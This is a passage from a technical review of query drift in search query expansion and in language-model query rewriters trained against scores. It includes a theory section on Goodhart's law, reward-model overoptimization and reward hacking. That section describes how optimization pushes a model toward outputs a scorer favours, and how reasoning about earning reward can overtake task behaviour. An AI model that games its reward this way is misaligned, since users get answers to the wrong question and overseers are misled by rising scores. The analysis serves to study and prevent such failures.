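On the first six sets, the method flagged 22 queries, of which expansion would have harmed nine and helped three. It missed most of the queries that expansion harmed, catching three of seven on TREC 8 and three of thirteen on TREC 6. A false alarm can also greatly reduce a query's average precision. On TREC 1–3, the method flagged one of the 100 queries, and the drop in the mean implies that this query lost about 0.39 in average precision by not being expanded.

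The most discouraging result came from the Query Track set, where expansion was about as likely to help the flagged queries as to hurt them. That set contains 1,804 phrasings of 50 topics, from a few keywords to long questions, so it reflects the variety of real requests better than the other sets do.

Word frequencies can't reveal some of the harm caused by expansion. Expansion harmed both "Lyme disease" and "Legionnaires' disease", but the method detected the harm only for "Lyme disease". "Lyme" has no other disease-related use in the collection, so its loss was easy to detect. "Legionnaire" also means a soldier or veteran, and the expanded search found documents about veterans and disease, which kept the distinctive words frequent. For "Milosevic, Mirjana Markovic", a relevant document had to mention Markovic. Her name became rarer after expansion, but the average hid this because other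 distinctive words became more common.

The method also ignores order within the top 100. In the heater example, both searches return the same five documents in different orders. The two distributions would be identical, so $D$ would be zero, even though the only useful page had dropped to last place.

Cronen-Townsend and colleagues also tested two simpler predictors. One was the clarity of the original query, on the theory that a query that already works well has little to gain. The other was the overlap between the two top-100 lists, an idea from the 2003 workshop. For each predictor, they measured the gap, in standard deviations, between the average scores of helped and harmed queries.

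| Predictor | Gap on TREC 6 | Gap on TREC 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Overlap | 0.29 | 1.01 |
| Word comparison ($D$) | 1.50 | 1.41 |

Clarity failed to predict whether expansion would help, because "salvaging, shipwreck, treasure", which expansion helped, had almost the same score as "supercritical fluids", which it harmed. Contrary to expectation, low overlap was associated with success on two collections, presumably because expansion had found good documents that the first search missed.

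Amati, Carpineto and Romano (2003), in *Fondazione Ugo Bordoni at TREC 2003*, used separate functions to predict how well a query would do and how much expansion would add. The second, called InfoQ, decided which queries to expand in their selective system, which beat full expansion overall. Their difficulty predictor, InfoDFR, looks at the top eight documents and adds up, over the query terms, how surprising each term's frequency there is:

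$$\text{score}(q) = \sum_{t \in q} -\log_2 \text{Prob}\bigl(\text{tf}(t \mid R) \mid \text{tf}(t \mid D)\bigr)$$

Here $\text{tf}(t \mid R)$ is the number of times the term occurs in those eight documents, and $\text{tf}(t \mid D)$ is the number of times it occurs in the whole collection. A high score means the first search found documents unusually rich in the query's words, which suggests the query is easy.

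Amati, Carpineto and Romano (2004), in *Fondazione Ugo Bordoni at TREC 2004*, compared the predicted ranking of topics by difficulty with the actual one in nine runs. Kendall's rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.33. A correlation of 0.3 means that the predictor puts about 65% of topic pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Difficulty is also only a rough guide to whether expansion will help, because a hard query has more room to improve but its top documents are more likely to be irrelevant.

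### Expansion within limits

Collins-Thompson (2009), in *Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization*, compared expansion to investing. The original query is the safe asset, and each added term is a bet. An existing expansion method supplies an estimate $p_i$ of how good each term is, and a program called REXP then chooses the weights $x_i$, between 0 and 1, that minimize

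$$-\,p^{\top}x + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,x^{\top}\Sigma\,x$$

The first part rewards promising terms. The second penalizes uncertainty, where $\Sigma$ describes how errors in the estimates vary together and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Collins-Thompson derived this penalty by assuming that the true values could lie anywhere in a region around the estimates and optimizing for the worst case.

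If "fire" and "cord" both have $p = 0.6$, and $\kappa$ and both variances are 1, the best weight for each word is 0.6 when their errors are independent. When their errors are perfectly correlated, the two weights should total 0.6. The smaller total makes sense if both words come from the same general guides, because they will probably be right or wrong together.

REXP also imposes constraints that keep every part of the query in play:

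- Query support sets a minimum weight for the user's own words. Collins-Thompson used 0.95 out of a possible 1, so "heater" could hardly outweigh "parrot".
- Aspect coverage requires each query word to have some related terms in the expansion.
- Aspect balance prevents the expansion from leaning too far towards one query word.

Collins-Thompson based the balance constraint on the findings of the 2003 workshop. The constraint assumes that each query word stands for a separate aspect of the user's need, an assumption Collins-Thompson calls simplistic. The program can also penalize each added word to keep the query short. Solving the program takes tens of milliseconds for a few hundred candidate terms.

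Collins-Thompson introduced the risk-reward curve to compare systems. The vertical axis is the percentage gain in mean average precision over no expansion. The horizontal axis is R-Loss, the number of relevant documents lost from the results of queries that got worse. Each point is one setting of the mixing weight, from 0 for the original query alone to 1 for the expansion alone. The curve starts at the origin, and a system is better if its curve is higher and further to the left. Comparing curves shows whether a safeguard improves the trade-off or only reduces expansion, which would move a system back along the same curve.

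On all six TREC collections, with 700 queries in total, REXP's curve was above and to the left of the curve for ordinary expansion, except for one short stretch. When the original and expanded queries were weighted equally, REXP reduced the number of relevant documents lost from the top 20 by between 21% and 77%. Two of its settings came from experiments with some of the TREC 1&2, 7 and 8 queries, so the web collections are a fairer test. Losses fell by 51% on WT10G and 32% on GOV2, and average gains rose on both.

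With the program, almost no queries still lost more than 60% of their average precision. But it left the riskiest queries unexpanded, so fewer scores more than doubled and more rose by less than 10%. When the expansion method was deliberately poor, favouring rare words, the program cut the average loss on WT10G from 35% to 6% but didn't eliminate it.

Query support, the constraint that keeps the user's words at a high weight, strongly affected the average gain but had little effect on losses. The penalty for correlated terms reduced losses more. Query support was therefore not enough to prevent harm, though it may have had little to add because most of the systems tested already mixed in the original query.

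### Average gain against harmed queries

Significant words models and REXP can be compared because the researchers tested both on the same topics from three collections. As before, the share of queries harmed is the highest value consistent with the robustness index. The actual share is probably lower for REXP, since queries it leaves unexpanded count as ties.

| Safeguard and collection | Average gain, ordinary expansion | With safeguard | Share harmed, ordinary expansion | With safeguard |
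|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant words, Robust04 | 17% | 18% | 30% | 27% |
| Significant words, WT10G | 17% | 22% | 37% | 35% |
| Significant words, GOV2 | 13% | 16% | 28% | 24% |
| REXP, Robust04 | 14% | 14% | 33% | 31% |
| REXP, WT10G | 5% | 14% | 51% | 36% |
| REXP, GOV2 | 7% | 10% | 45% | 37% |

Dehghani and colleagues tuned the expansion method they compared against, while Collins-Thompson used a standard system's usual settings, which did badly on the web collections. On all three collections, Dehghani and colleagues' search system scored higher without expansion than Collins-Thompson's did with REXP. Some of REXP's gain may therefore come from correcting poor settings, so its larger improvements don't show that it is the better safeguard.

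Neither safeguard lowered the average in these tests, but many safeguards do. Drift and successful expansion both come from giving weight to words the user didn't type, so a safeguard that keeps the query closer to the original tends to reduce both the gains and the losses.

For selective expansion, the cost is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the chance that expansion would harm a flagged query, $L$ the average loss when it harms, and $G$ the average gain when it helps. Leaving flagged queries alone raises the mean only if

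$$pL > (1-p)\,G, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

In the earlier invented example of ten queries, $G$ is about 0.108 and $L$ about 0.088, so $p$ must be above 55% for a predictor to improve the mean. Only 40% of those queries get worse, so $p$ must be well above that base rate. A developer who counts losses double needs only 38%, and would do better to expand none of the ten than all of them. Selecting by the mean with a weak predictor therefore favours expanding nearly every query, including many that expansion harms.

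## Theory: when optimizing a score should pull a rewrite off topic

Rocchio's formula and RM3 add terms by a fixed rule, regardless of how well the last search went. A trained rewriter changes in response to its scores, so it can learn to drift if drifting raises them. Whether it learns to drift depends largely on how developers compute the score.

### Three kinds of score

Developers who train a rewriter $p$ on a downstream score often try to maximize

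$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,S(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $x$ is the original request, $y$ is the rewrite and $S$ is the score. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, give this objective for a rewriter of image prompts. The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, where the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is typically the rewriter as it was before this stage of training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it, so a smaller $\beta$ means more optimization pressure.

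A label-based score compares the results with something that developers attached to the original request before any rewriting. In *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Retriever-Specific Query Rewriter with Unstructured Real-World Documents*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions from company documents, so each question came with a document that answers it. The main part of their score is the nDCG of that document in the top three results for the rewrite, which is 1 if the document comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third and 0 otherwise.

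A request-aware score measures the output against the original request. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a rewriter called Promptist, whose score uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. If $c$ is the similarity between the new image and the user's original prompt, this part of the score is $\min(20c - 5.6,\ 0)$. It is zero when $c$ is at least 0.28, and each 0.01 drop in $c$ below that lowers it by 0.2.

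A request-blind score judges the output alone, or against the rewrite. Promptist's score also includes a request-blind part, the new image's aesthetic rating minus the rating of the image from the original prompt. The original image's rating is the same for every rewrite of a given prompt, so subtracting it can't affect which rewrite scores best. The similarity and aesthetic parts also trade off against each other. A rewrite that lowers the similarity from 0.28 to 0.26 loses 0.4 points, so an aesthetic gain of more than 0.4 still raises the total score.

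In the running example, the parrot owner asks "are electric heaters safe for parrots" (A). Rewrite B asks whether heater fumes are dangerous to pet parrots, and rewrite C asks how to use an electric heater safely at home. Here $o(y)$ is the output and $\ell_x$ is the label, and the scores treat C as follows:

| Kind of score | Form | Penalty for dropping the parrot |
|---|---|---|
| Label-based | $m(o(y), \ell_x)$ | Yes, if the labelled page falls in the results |
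| Request-aware | $j(x, o(y))$ | Yes, if the judge notices |
| Request-blind | $j(o(y))$ or $j(y, o(y))$ | None |

A label tests fidelity only indirectly, because a rewrite that loses a constraint but still finds the labelled page gets the full score. But the label stays the same when the rewrite changes, so a rewriter can't raise its score by making the question easier.

Optimizing a request-blind score can pull a rewrite off topic because the request $x$ doesn't appear in the score's formula. Without a KL penalty, the best rewrite for one request would be the best for all of them, so a perfect optimizer could send the same text whatever the user typed. Only the reference model connects the rewrite to the request, and only indirectly, through whatever tendencies it had before training.

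Drift requires more than the absence of a penalty for changing the topic. Off-topic rewrites must also score higher than faithful ones, as they do when general advice on heaters makes a more polished reply than an honest answer about parrots. If they scored no better, training would not systematically favor them.

### The best rewriter under a KL penalty

For a single request, define the distribution

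$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{S(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{S(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $S(y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\Bigl[S(y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Bigr] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

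$Z$ doesn't depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is zero when $p = p^*$ and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the optimum. Under $p^*$, each rewrite's probability is its probability under the reference model times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one rewrite scores $\beta$ higher than another, its odds against the other are about 2.7 times higher than under the reference model.

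Suppose the reference model produces only A, B and C, with these invented values:

| Rewrite | Reference probability | Score | Fidelity | Score × fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (unchanged) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B (fumes and parrots) | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| C (general heater safety) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The formula then gives these shares:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Mean score | Mean fidelity |
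|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 50% | 19% | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 44% | 46% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | under 1% | 5% | 95% | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The score rises and fidelity falls at every step. At $\beta = 0.1$, almost one answer in five is about the wrong question, but the result could easily be mistaken for a success because the most common rewrite is B, a good one.

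Searching for a high score without training has the same effect. A system that samples several candidates from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score picks C whenever C is among them. This happens 19% of the time with four candidates and 95% of the time with 60.

Multiplying the score by fidelity makes B the best choice. At $\beta = 0.02$, B gets 94% of the probability, A gets 6% and C gets almost none. Mean fidelity stays at 0.95. If developers instead subtract a penalty of $\lambda(1 - \text{fidelity})$ from the score, B is best for any $\lambda$ between about 0.18 and 2. C is still best below that range, and leaving the request alone is best above it.

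*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) applies the same exponential formula to a chatbot with three possible outputs. Their starting probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature that favours the rare output, so the rare output gets the highest reward. Before optimization, the reward is still positively correlated with acceptability, because the rare output is too improbable to affect the correlation much. A developer who checked the reward only on the starting model's outputs would therefore find nothing wrong.

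The formula describes an ideal endpoint because it assumes that the rewriter can learn a separate distribution for every request and that training runs until nothing more can be gained. In real training, the rewriter also learns only from the rewrites it samples. With groups of eight samples, the size Cha and colleagues used, a rewrite with a 5% probability appears in about a third of groups, but one with a probability of one in a million might never appear, however high its score.

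### When the judge makes mistakes

A request-aware score penalizes C only to the extent that the judge recognizes that the reply misses the question. In the example, suppose that an LLM judge estimates fidelity and multiplies it into the score. If the judge rates B correctly, C scores higher than B once the judge rates C's fidelity above about 0.83, when its true fidelity is 0.40. A long, confident reply about heater safety might cause an error that large, especially if it mentions pets in passing.

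Many errors in a score are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks all outputs correctly, so choosing the best of many samples can't systematically lower their true quality. The same holds for the KL-penalized optimum, because the constant cancels out in the rescaling. Errors matter when they favour some outputs over others. The paper cites a prompt optimization example from Wahi (2026), in which changing the prompt raised a measure of how well a model's explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score rose because the model imitated the vocabulary of the expected explanations, but it got no better at identifying defects.

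Errors in the reward can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts imperfect rewards by their effect on policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. It discusses earlier work showing that such training progresses slowly when the reward varies little between outputs. A judge that exaggerated B's advantage over A could therefore speed up useful learning, even though its scores would be inaccurate.

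For judges that only accept or reject an output, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a simple boundary. Let $J$ be the share of good outputs that the judge accepts minus the share of bad outputs that it accepts:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Noise mostly slows learning when $J$ is positive, but when $J$ is negative, training makes the model worse. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise showed the predicted reversal at $J = 0$.

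Almost any usable judge accepts good outputs more often than bad ones overall, but it can still tend to accept a particular group of bad outputs. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of short, qualified answers about parrots, 20% of off-topic replies in general and 85% of polished guides to heater safety. Its $J$ may well be positive over all replies, but between the parrot answers and the polished guides it is $0.70 - 0.85 = -0.15$, so training pushes towards the guides.

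A KL penalty limits this damage only under some conditions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the score as true utility plus an error. If the error is light-tailed (extreme values are very rare) and independent of utility, optimizing with a KL penalty raises true utility. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no gain in true utility, even with the penalty. A judge's rating between 0 and 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, so the heavy-tailed result applies mainly to unbounded scores. The light-tailed result doesn't fit query drift well either, because it requires errors independent of utility, and C scores highly because it avoids the hard part of the question.

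### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

The general idea is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace the modern wording to Hoskin (1996) and many of the law's main ideas to Campbell (1969) and Goodhart (1975).

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in chatbots. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a chatbot's replies against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of $n$ replies, and checked the results with the gold model.

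The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and on the method. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods.

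Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The heater example is similar. Changing $\beta$ moves the rewriter along a path from A towards C, but no value of $\beta$ makes it mostly produce B and avoid C.

To explain their curves, Gao and colleagues used four types of Goodhart effect from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant:

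- In the regressional type, the score is the truth plus independent noise. Selecting high scores partly selects lucky ones, so quality improves less than the score suggests. With well-behaved noise it never falls.
- In the extremal type, optimization produces outputs unlike those the scorer learned from. Gao and colleagues think this explains most of the decline.
- In the causal type, the score rewards something that merely accompanies quality, such as length.
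- In the adversarial type, the model actively manipulates the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this.

Drift under a request-blind score is closest to a case they mention under the extremal type, in which the proxy omits a relevant feature. But C is an ordinary sentence, and its reply may be excellent. C can score highest even if the scorer rates every reply accurately on what it measures, because its input doesn't include the owner's question. The larger proxies that helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments would not fix this omission.

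The curve also appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't prevent the decline. Switching from GRPO to DPO is therefore unlikely to protect a rewriter if the preferences come from the same faulty score.

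Besides rising and then falling, true quality can keep improving, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions, according to work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The heater example can produce two of these patterns if we roughly measure a reply's usefulness to the owner as score times fidelity. With the original probabilities, mean usefulness falls from the start, from 0.61 to 0.58 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.34 at $\beta = 0.02$. If C starts at 1% and A at 64%, mean usefulness first rises slightly, from 0.620 to 0.625 at $\beta = 0.1$, because B becomes more likely relative to A, then falls to 0.39 at $\beta = 0.02$ as C becomes dominant.

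*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) says overoptimization can be defined as a regime where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Drift can begin well before that. In the version where C starts at 1%, its share exceeds 4% by the time average usefulness is near its peak. Developers who stopped at the peak would avoid overoptimization but still ship a rewriter that drifts four times as often as the original.

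*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, goes further and calls overoptimization a structural guarantee when a scorer compresses a complicated goal into a simpler measure. It argues that optimization then systematically pushes a model towards whatever the scorer ignores. The harmless errors above show that this is too strong as a general rule. The model is free to change a property that the scorer ignores, but optimization pushes it to do so only if the property is related to the score.

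### How training spreads a trait that nobody rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make this relation exact. They define a trait as any measurable property of a request and its output, and show that its average level $T$ changes in one training step by

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly each output shows the trait, and $\omega$ is the factor by which training changed that output's probability. This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Traits that accompany rewarded outputs become more common, even if the reward doesn't depend on them.

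Fidelity is a trait in this sense, because C is equally unfaithful whichever version of the rewriter produced it. For the optimum $p^*$, mean fidelity changes with $1/\beta$ at a rate equal to the covariance between fidelity and score. In the heater example, this covariance is about −0.006 before training and −0.017 at $\beta = 0.05$. Fidelity therefore falls about three times as fast once C is common, so a check early in training would underestimate the problem.

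Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on a small language model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half of the time, five of nine training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 25% of the time or less, the effect stayed near zero. The equation's estimate of the total change, averaged over the runs in each condition, was within 0.016 of the measured value. However, the estimate uses each output's probability both before and after the update, so it can only account for changes that have already happened.

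The reward in this experiment was correct for every answer, so label-based scores can spread drift too. If most training questions about heaters have a general safety guide as their labelled page, dropping details such as "for parrots" may raise the average score, and the rewriter may keep dropping them when they matter. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward. For a rewriter, this would be an anchor like the fidelity penalty above.

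*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The aim is to find and remove the causes of unwanted traits. For rewriters, that would mean finding which part of a combined score, such as Promptist's aesthetic rating or its similarity term, causes a loss of fidelity.

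### How far the comparison with feedback expansion holds

Pseudo-relevance feedback uses a system's top-ranked documents as evidence of what the user wants, and score-based training uses the system's high-scoring outputs in the same way. If that evidence is misleading, both methods reinforce the mistake and tend to neglect the part of a request that the system handles worst.

RM3 gives the original query a fixed share of the new query, which feedback cannot reduce. A KL penalty guarantees no minimum share of faithful rewrites, and that share can fall to almost nothing as $\beta$ shrinks. The penalty also ties the rewriter to the reference model rather than to the user's words, so if the reference model already drops constraints, the penalty helps preserve that behavior.

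Errors from feedback are also confined to one query. If the documents for one query pull it towards fire safety, the next query is unaffected. A trained rewriter uses the same weights for every request, so a habit that raises scores on average can end up in all of its rewrites. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a mathematical toy model, suggests that diverse training tasks can encourage this. In the model, reasoning about how to earn reward can overtake task-specific behaviour even if it is rare at first, provided the tasks are diverse enough. The post isn't about rewriters, but a stock phrase that raises every score has the same advantage. Yun and colleagues report that reinforcement learning often led an image-prompt rewriter to add similar endings to different prompts.

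The comparison can also make training look worse than it is. Feedback methods get no signal about whether an expansion worked, whereas a rewriter trained on a good label-based score does. The rewriter could learn which requests to leave alone, which selective expansion methods couldn't predict reliably.

In the TREC experiments, drift usually lowered the score for the affected query, so a query-by-query breakdown could reveal it. But a request-blind score can rise as the rewrite drifts, and then even that breakdown won't reveal the harm.

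### Five predictions

The search experiments and the theory together predict the following for trained rewriters.

1. **Average scores should rise while a minority of requests get worse results.** Training maximizes a mean, so a habit that gains 0.05 on 80% of requests and loses 0.10 on the other 20% is worth learning. The losses should be concentrated on requests that look like the majority but need different treatment. If a rewriter improved the average and harmed almost no one, it would count against this prediction.

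2. **Drift should increase with optimization pressure.** More training steps, a smaller $\beta$ or more candidates should widen the gap between score and fidelity, provided that the score favours some off-topic rewrites. With an accurate label-based score, fidelity could stay level or improve.

3. **Rewrites should drift towards whatever the scorer favours.** An aesthetic score should add polish and visual style, and a chat judge should favour questions that have full, confident answers. This prediction is the most useful for identifying the cause, because general damage from training would have no particular direction. Changing the scorer and keeping everything else the same should change the direction of drift.

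4. **An anchor in the score should reduce drift.** Some drift should remain where the judge makes mistakes. A KL penalty alone should mostly delay drift.

5. **Drifted rewrites should do less harm when the original request stays in use.** A search engine can merge the results for both versions, and a chatbot can receive the user's words along with the rewrite. This limits the damage from a bad rewrite but doesn't make bad rewrites less common. If developers train the rewriter inside such a system, it may even drift more, because the original request makes up for its mistakes and they cost it little in score.

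## Experiments with language-model rewriting that is not trained on a score

Rewriting with a language model harms some queries even when the model was not trained to raise a score. In recent experiments, it lowered the retrieval score of between 13% and 35% of queries, roughly as many as RM3 harmed. Only part of that harm is query drift, and none of these experiments measured how much.

### How untrained models rewrite queries

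The methods in this section mostly work by prompting a language model. For the parrot owner's question, a keyword method such as GenQR might add "space heater", "cockatiel" and "fumes". GenQREnsemble prompts the model ten times with differently worded instructions and merges the outputs.

Other methods, like Query2Doc, generate whole passages. HyDE has a model write a fictitious relevant document, then searches for real documents that resemble it. The fictitious document can contain false statements and still retrieve the right ones. MUGI generates five passages and gives the original query extra weight so that the passages don't outweigh it. CSQE and LameR first show the model some top-ranked documents, so they partly depend on the first search, as pseudo-relevance feedback does.

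A system can also search with several reformulations and merge the results, or replace the query with a single rewrite.

### Gains depend on the search engine

In *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023) tested eleven expansion techniques with 24 retrieval models. Expansion helped weak models and generally hurt strong ones, except on very long queries. On 43 web-search questions from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, HyDE raised the nDCG@10 of DPR, an early neural retriever, from 0.384 to 0.572. It lowered the score of MonoT5-3B, a much stronger model, from 0.717 to 0.677. Weller and colleagues suggest that the added text brings in noise, which makes it harder to tell the best documents apart.

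Newer results fit this rule less well. In a reproducibility study, Bigdeli and colleagues ran ten methods under the same conditions on nine test sets, with four language models and three search engines (BM25, SPLADE and BGE). SPLADE matches words, as BM25 does, but also adds related terms automatically. BGE is a dense retriever, which turns each text into a list of numbers and finds documents whose numbers are close to the query's.

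The table below uses their scores for GPT-4.1 on eight of the test sets. Ten methods on eight sets give 80 comparisons with the original queries for each search engine.

| Search engine | Mean nDCG@10, original queries | Mean with MUGI | Comparisons in which expansion raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.439 | 0.546 | 79 of 80 |
| SPLADE | 0.559 | 0.528 | 18 of 80 |
| BGE | 0.599 | 0.624 | 50 of 80 |

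Expansion helped the weakest engine most. SPLADE, which was not the strongest, benefited least, probably because it already expands queries. On the 2019 questions, BGE scored 0.702 without expansion, and eight of the ten methods raised that score. Weller and colleagues had found that expansion lowered the score by 0.045 for GTE Large, a dense retriever that scored 0.700 on the same questions. They used the older GPT-3.5 and a different expansion method, and either difference could explain the contrast.

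The table leaves out the ninth set, DL-HARD, because its BGE baseline looks wrong. The reproducibility study reports 0.178 for the original queries, while *ADORE* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.379 for the same retriever and test set. The two papers' scores for the expanded queries match exactly. With the higher baseline, only five of the ten methods improve on the original queries, and the reproducibility study's most striking gain for a dense retriever mostly disappears.

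The choice of language model also matters. Bigdeli and colleagues ranked the methods separately for GPT-4.1 and its small version, GPT-4.1 nano. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.35 on DL-HARD and 0.52 on six other test sets, and neither was statistically significant.

### Which queries get worse

Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, looked at individual queries. A small language model, Ministral 8B, received an instruction to preserve the original intent while improving clarity and adding relevant context. A dense retriever then searched with the rewrite alone. These are the results for one of the retrievers, MPNet:

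| Test set | Queries | nDCG@10, original | nDCG@10, rewritten | Share of queries that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance questions) | 648 | 0.500 | 0.448 | 35% |
| TREC-COVID (pandemic research) | 50 | 0.513 | 0.559 | 32% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 300 | 0.656 | 0.655 | 13% |

The TREC-COVID result repeats the older pattern, since the average score rose by 9% while scores fell on about a third of the queries. The gain is uncertain because there were only 50 queries. The FiQA result is worse than the older pattern. RM3 helped more queries than it hurt in the TREC experiments, but on FiQA rewriting raised the score by more than 0.01 on 19% of queries and lowered it by more than 0.01 on 35%.

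Kotte also calculated that a system that always chose the better of the original query and its rewrite would score 0.530 on FiQA, 0.082 higher than one that rewrote every query. That gap comes entirely from the 35% of queries that rewriting made worse, so their losses were large, averaging about 0.23 each.

Replacing the query may be part of the reason. Kotte's rewrites lowered BGE's FiQA score by 8.7%. The ten methods in the reproducibility study, which generally keep the original query and add to it, changed BGE's score on the same questions by between −3.4% and +5.7%. The language models and prompts also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

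The share of FiQA queries harmed by rewriting depended on the wording of the instruction. It fell to 24% when Kotte told the model to keep all technical terms, names and numbers and to add no new constraints, and rose to 42% when the prompt let the model add clarifying context and expand abbreviations.

Predicting the harm was about as hard as it had been for the older selective methods. Kotte trained a simple classifier and gave it an advantage by letting it use the known relevant documents. It ranked a harmed query above an unharmed one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using it to skip risky rewrites gave a score of 0.499 on FiQA, no better than never rewriting. *When Does Query Expansion Help Agent Memory?* (2026) uses a simpler signal, the similarity score of the top result, to decide whether to rewrite.

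### Drift, unfamiliar words and invented facts

Kotte read the 20 FiQA queries with the worst losses and found four kinds of failure. In each of these examples, the score fell to zero.

| Original query | Rewrite | Score before | Is it drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How does 'taking over payments' work?" | Adds "in e-commerce platforms" | 0.83 | Yes, the question was about personal finance |
| "Tax: 1099 paper form" | "Form 1099-NEC tax filing instructions" | 0.63 | Yes, it narrows the request to one variant of the form |
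| "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" | "How can I rollover stock into my Roth IRA?" | 1.0 | Probably |
| "Does doing your 'research'/'homework' on stocks make any sense?" | "Is conducting independent research on stocks beneficial?" | 1.0 | No |

Kotte treats the Roth IRA example as a change of vocabulary, because the relevant document uses only "transfer". But a rollover usually means moving money from one retirement account to another, so the rewrite asks a narrower question. It also asks how to do something when the user asked whether it was possible.

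The last rewrite keeps the meaning but loses its entire retrieval score because it drops the phrase "doing your homework", which the relevant document uses. Kotte doesn't say how many of the 20 queries fell into each group, and these were the worst cases, so they wouldn't be representative anyway.

To explain the losses, Kotte measured the vocabulary overlap ratio, the share of a query's distinct words that appear somewhere in its relevant documents:

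$$\text{VOR}(q) = \frac{|W(q) \cap W(D_q)|}{|W(q)|}$$

$W(q)$ is the set of words in the query and $W(D_q)$ is the set of words in its relevant documents. On FiQA, rewriting with the standard prompt lowered the average overlap ratio from 0.564 to 0.550, a small but statistically significant drop. The cautious prompt lowered the ratio more (by 0.025, against 0.014) but harmed fewer queries, so reduced overlap can't fully explain the harm.

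The ratio also does not measure fidelity. Suppose the parrot owner's query has the content words "electric", "heaters", "safe" and "parrots", and the one relevant page contains "space heaters", "safe" and "cockatiels". The ratio is 2/4. Deleting "parrots" raises it to 2/3, even though the query loses its most important constraint.

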